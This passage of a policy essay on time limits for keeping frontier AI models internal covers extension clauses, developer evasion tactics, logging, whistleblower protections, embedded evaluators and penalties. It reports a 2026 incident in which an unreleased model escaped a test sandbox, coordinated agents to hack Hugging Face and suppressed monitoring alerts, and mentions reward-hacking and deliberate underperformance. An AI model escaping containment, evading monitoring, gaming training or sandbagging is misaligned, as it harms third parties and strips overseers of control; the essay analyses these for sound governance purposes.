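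Stopping internal use wouldn't stop training. The AI Futures piece notes that a model too dangerous to deploy anywhere might also be too dangerous to train, because someone could steal it or it could persuade people to deploy it. A regulator that believes a model is that dangerous needs the power to halt its development, which an exception to a release deadline doesn't provide.

A narrower condition would avoid much of this. The developer could keep testing the model, building safeguards, securing its own systems and doing approved safety research, but couldn't use the model to develop a more capable one. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first, which suggests that companies can tell at least some of this work apart. If the ground for the extension is the model's own behaviour, the permitted work should also take place in an isolated environment. An illustrative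 clause might read:

The reviewer may extend the release deadline for a listed capability by up to 30 days at a time. The developer must show that the capability exceeds what the public can already use, and that independent testers have found its safeguards inadequate or its behaviour unsafe. The developer must still declare the system and give evaluators access when due. During the extension, the developer may use the system only for testing, safeguards, defensive security and safety research that the reviewer has approved. If the reviewer does not decide within 14 days of a complete application, the deadline is extended once by 14 days under the same conditions.

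The phrase "safety research" would be the hardest to apply. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better researcher. The reviewer would have to judge such projects one at a time, with help from people who understand them, most of whom work for the developers. The reviewer could allow experiments whose results the developer shares with evaluators and refuse those whose results the developer wants to keep secret. Developers would then gain less private advantage from capability research mislabeled as safety research, though the rule wouldn't separate the two perfectly.

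## Evasion, detection and penalties

A reviewer who has to distinguish safety research from capability research relies heavily on the developer's own description of its work. Most terms of a time limit depend on such descriptions, so a developer can often comply with the wording and still keep its lead. The table lists seven ways to do this, roughly in the order the opportunities arise.

| What the developer does | Drafting remedy | Record that would reveal it | What could stay hidden |
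|---|---|---|---|
| Calls internal deployment "testing" | Count any use whose output enters products, code or research | Computing used; logs of which model wrote each code change | Staff who read a test's output and act on it |
| Postpones the evaluation that starts the deadline | Treat an overdue test as passed | Saved checkpoints, which an auditor can test later | Checkpoints that the developer deleted |
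| Understates scores | Have an outsider run the test, and require every score | Raw evaluation logs | Skills the test doesn't measure |
| Confines the model to a small team | Set no minimum number of users | Access lists; computing used by each model | A few important questions that need little computing |
| Moves use to an affiliate or abroad | Cover every organisation under common control, wherever its computers are | Transfers of weights; contracts; cloud bills | Use in a country that refuses inspection |
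| Releases a weakened, rate-limited or very expensive version | Test what customers get, cap the price and set a minimum capacity | Paired tests of both versions; sales figures | A gap in work the tests don't cover |
| Renews extensions without end | Make each renewal harder, and publish it | Staff and computing assigned to the missing safeguards | Slow work that looks like a hard problem |

### How the remedies would work

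A model can pass gradually from experiments to daily use, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that there may be no single moment that clearly counts as deployment. Computing records would settle many unclear cases. For example, if a full set of evaluations takes 50,000 chip-hours and a model supposedly still in testing used 3 million last month, the evaluations would account for less than 2% of that use.

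An auditor can use saved checkpoints to reconstruct a date that the developer avoided recording. If scores rise steadily and the last of 32 checkpoints reaches the listed level, five tests are enough to find the first checkpoint that reached it, because each test halves the number of candidates. The auditor would need a few repeat tests near the boundary because of measurement error.

A company can understate a model's ability without reporting a false score. If a test has a standard error of two points, a company that runs it ten times and reports the lowest result will understate the model's ability by about three points on average. It could also submit the weakest version of the model, and it may have many to choose from. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* cites a finding that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A model might also deliberately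 underperform, which is another reason not to rely on test scores alone.

For small teams, the most useful figure is probably internal models' share of the computing used to run models inside the company. Charnock and colleagues would average this share over the month before each report. If reports were due every 90 days, a company could use a model heavily for two months and stop using it for the third, so a time limit would need an average over the whole period. Even that average would barely change if an executive asked an internal model how to outmanoeuvre a rival, because the request would use almost no computing.

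New York's RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so a developer could argue that a model it built and used elsewhere falls outside the law. A developer could also get around a test based on common control by licensing the weights to a separate company run by its former staff, then claiming that outsiders have access. The law should count such a partner as an insider if the developer chose it and the two share research.

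A developer can almost completely defeat a release duty by charging a high price. Suppose a task costs the developer $2 in computing, staff run 5 million tasks a month, and outsiders must pay $200 a task. Staff use costs the company $10 million a month, while outsiders would pay $1 billion for the same amount of work. Capping the price at three times the computing cost would reduce the outsiders' bill to $30 million. The regulator would have to audit the costs and allow for real shortages of chips. It should also buy access through ordinary customer accounts and test the model repeatedly without warning, in case the developer weakens it after release.

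Reviewers can judge an extension request more easily if they also see the company's staffing records. If a developer says it needs another 30 days to finish a classifier but has only three people working on it, the reviewer can reasonably ask why it has not assigned more.

### What outsiders learned from the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, outsiders learned about an unreleased OpenAI model because it helped break into another company. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the AI escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and an unknown vulnerability to reach the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over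 Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased.

| Date in 2026 | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators described how the agents behaved |
| 16 November | The exact models were still not public |

The public therefore waited ten days from the start of the attack to learn who was responsible, and 46 days for a detailed account. The investigators, working with METR, spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' unsanctioned message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. MINT Research reports that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose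 in training. OpenAI covered part of this itself, reporting that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced it. The source for the November entry is *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026).

Outsiders learned a great deal about this internal model, but only after it had harmed someone who could complain. A model that quietly helped its developer with research would have left no victim. The attack also happened during an evaluation, so a time limit that ignores testing might not have started, even though the model could already do serious harm. A declaration duty should therefore cover capabilities that a developer discovers in testing, as the earlier sample definition does by counting systems at any stage of development.

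### Logs and paired tests

A regulator can check reports of internal use against the developer's total computing power. If a company has 100,000 chips and reports using 60,000 for training, 25,000 for customers and 5,000 for staff, it still has to explain the other 10,000. Cloud bills and electricity records give an independent figure for the total, which is harder to falsify than a log of who used which model.

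The categories are less reliable than the total. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, so some useful work could pass as training. An auditor would have to sample the tasks to tell the two apart. If the "training" tasks are the company's current research problems and staff use the answers, the model is doing real work.

Logs can also be incomplete without any human dishonesty. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Associated Press, cites the company's disclosure in October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Records used to enforce a law need better protection than that. The duty to keep them could be short, with three years as an illustrative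 period:

> A developer shall record, for every system its staff use, the date of first use, the people and programs with access, the computing power used each day, and where the outputs went. It shall keep these records and each system's checkpoints for three years, in a form that neither its staff nor its models can alter.

An auditor comparing the internal and public versions of a model needs questions that the developer hasn't seen. In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Google tried keeping questions secret with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its owner can't read. After both sides approved the code, encrypted questions and model weights went into the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. An auditor could put the same questions to both versions this way, without the developer seeing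 the questions or the auditor getting the weights.

The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that fits on one chip. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the proprietary code, and Google's own services signed the report confirming what had run. An enclave also can't establish that the weights a company supplies belong to the model its staff use, so the auditor still needs the access logs or someone inside the building.

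### Whistleblowers

Staff know when they got access to a model, so they can expose a false start date more easily than any outsider. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen explain that a developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. The same protection covers reports of a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

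Keeping a model internal for too long is rarely a catastrophic danger in itself, so California's general labour law would protect employees who report it better than whistleblower rules limited to catastrophic dangers. The labour law protects every employee in the state who reports a breach of any state or federal statute, which would automatically include a statutory time limit. It might also protect employees who report a breach of a voluntary limit if the developer wrote that limit into the safety framework it must publish, since SB 53 makes those commitments binding.

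New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protections for employees. Since August 2026, EU law has protected staff whose contracts it governs. Moving an internal model to another state or country could therefore also move it away from the employees with the strongest protection.

The law also matters less if nobody recognises a breach. An employee may not know that a model reached a listed capability level, or that an earlier team used it for two months. It would help if companies told their staff each model's start date and deadline. If a company restricts a model to five people, there are only five potential whistleblowers, and the leadership probably trusts all of them.

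A dispute at OpenAI exposed another gap in the California laws, which name officials, supervisors and certain colleagues as recipients of disclosures, but not private evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. A drafter who wants evaluators to enforce a deadline should add accredited evaluators to the list of recipients.

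### Annual audits

Illinois will be the first of the three states discussed here to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Its SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, they must commission an independent compliance audit every year and publish a summary.

An annual audit is slow compared with a 90-day limit. A company could start using a model in January, keep it internal until September and replace it before an auditor arrived in December. The auditor could still find the breach if the records survived, but the company would already have benefited from using the model. The Illinois audit checks compliance with that state's duties, which don't include a release deadline. It would be useful for a time limit mostly because it creates a system in which a legislature could later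 require auditors to check start dates and extensions.

As with extensions, a developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Assigning auditors from an approved list would be a simple way to apply this rule, if enough qualified auditors exist. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

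### What became of the September pledges

An evaluator who works inside the company can notice a new model as soon as staff start using it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version comes too late. Greenblatt makes a similar argument about reports tied to release.

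On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, and that the company had also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. The table covers the arrangements with the clearest terms.

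| Evaluator | Company | Team or length | Subject | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | – | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models work against OpenAI's controls | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
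| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Covers only evaluations from the later stages of training |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misaligned behaviour and monitoring | First phase covers one training run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | – | Debugging and monitoring of training runs | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the outside access needed to enforce a time limit. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. The date a time limit starts might be commercially sensitive enough to redact,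 so a law should let evaluators report dates to the regulator without redactions.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes internal deployment in its scope, and Apollo may publicly describe the limits of its access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not merely because it looks bad. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

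Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She notes that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

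Slack messages announcing a new model to staff would be important for enforcing a deadline, because they would be among the best evidence of when internal deployment began. An evaluator with access to only one model or training run might never see a better model that another team is using.

Independence is a separate problem because both companies choose their evaluators. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

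The existing programmes could still be adapted quite easily. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. One such claim could be that no model above a listed level has been in internal use for more than 90 days without release or an extension. To check this, evaluators would need access to every internal model and a permanent presence, because a company could start using its best model the week after a six-week or four-month visit ended.

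### What happened when trial results had a deadline

A US law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, sets a comparable deadline for many clinical trials. Sponsors must post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of the trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the last participant's data on the main outcome. Sponsors can get more time in some cases, such as while a new drug awaits approval.

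DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre published the cohort study *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* in The Lancet in 2020. They downloaded the register every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due.

| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results on time | 1,722 | 41% |
| Results late | 964 | 23% |
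| No results | 1,523 | 36% |

The median delay from trial completion to reporting was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. The odds of complying were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and about twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. This suggests that much of the non-compliance came from small organisations without staff to handle reporting, though an observational study can't establish the cause.

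Compliance was not much better in later years. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that about half of 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, with results due in 2019 or 2020, had not met the reporting requirements.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a trial sponsor more than $10,000 a day, but by the end of 2024 it had issued no fines and only a handful of formal notices of noncompliance, the first to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021. The agency also sends private warning letters, and has said that most recipients then comply. A letter about a particular trial seems to work better than a general threat that nobody expects the agency to carry out.

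The group behind the Lancet study has publicized overdue trials since early 2018 through the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website that lists them by sponsor and adds up the fines the government could have collected. This publicity was not followed by better compliance between July 2018 and the end of the study. However, that period was short, and the study had no comparison group, so compliance might have fallen without the tracker.

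A public list of AI developers that miss the deadline might work better. It would name perhaps five companies, all of which care what customers, investors and recruits think of them, instead of thousands of sponsors that few people have heard of. Those companies also resemble the large commercial sponsors that complied most often. But a developer that keeps a model internal could gain a research lead that far outweighs the embarrassment, whereas a university that forgets to post its results gains almost nothing.

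The tracker is possible only because the register shows when each trial ended, which lets anyone count the days since then. For internal models, the early public announcements suggested above would supply the start dates.

### How large a penalty would have to be

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is little for a frontier developer. In the earlier illustration, a company gained $2 million a day by keeping its model internal. If a court treated a 90-day delay as one violation, the company would gain $180 million and pay at most $1 million in fines.

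Deterrence depends as much on the chance of getting caught as on the size of the fine. If a company gains g dollars for each day of delay and expects to be fined with probability p, the daily fine has to exceed g/p to deter it. With a gain of $2 million a day and a one-in-four chance, the fine has to exceed $8 million a day. Better logs that raised the chance to one in two would halve that threshold to $4 million. Nobody knows the actual gain, and it would grow if AI sped up research, so a percentage of the developer's revenue or computing budget may remain adequate for longer than a fixed sum, although revenue would be a poor basis for a company with no sales.

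The clinical trial record suggests making the fine automatic. It could start the day after the deadline, and the regulator would have to publish its reasons for waiving any of it. Honest mistakes would justify some waivers. Lower fines for companies that report their own breaches would also help, because a developer facing $8 million a day would otherwise have a strong reason to hide a late model.

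California's case against OpenAI shows how other laws might apply in the meantime. The Attorney General sued on 16 November 2026, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. Bonk reports that the state seeks $2,500 per violation. He counts 80 known incidents. If each were one violation, the total would be only $200,000, but a court could count violations differently. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up profits from practices the state calls risky and change those practices. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

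A similar order could be the most effective penalty for breaking a time limit. A court could bar the developer from using the overdue model for research until it complied, without having to estimate what the extra days were worth. The developer might already have used that model to build a better one, so the order would have to cover any successors too. Identifying those successors would require the same logs needed to enforce the time limit.
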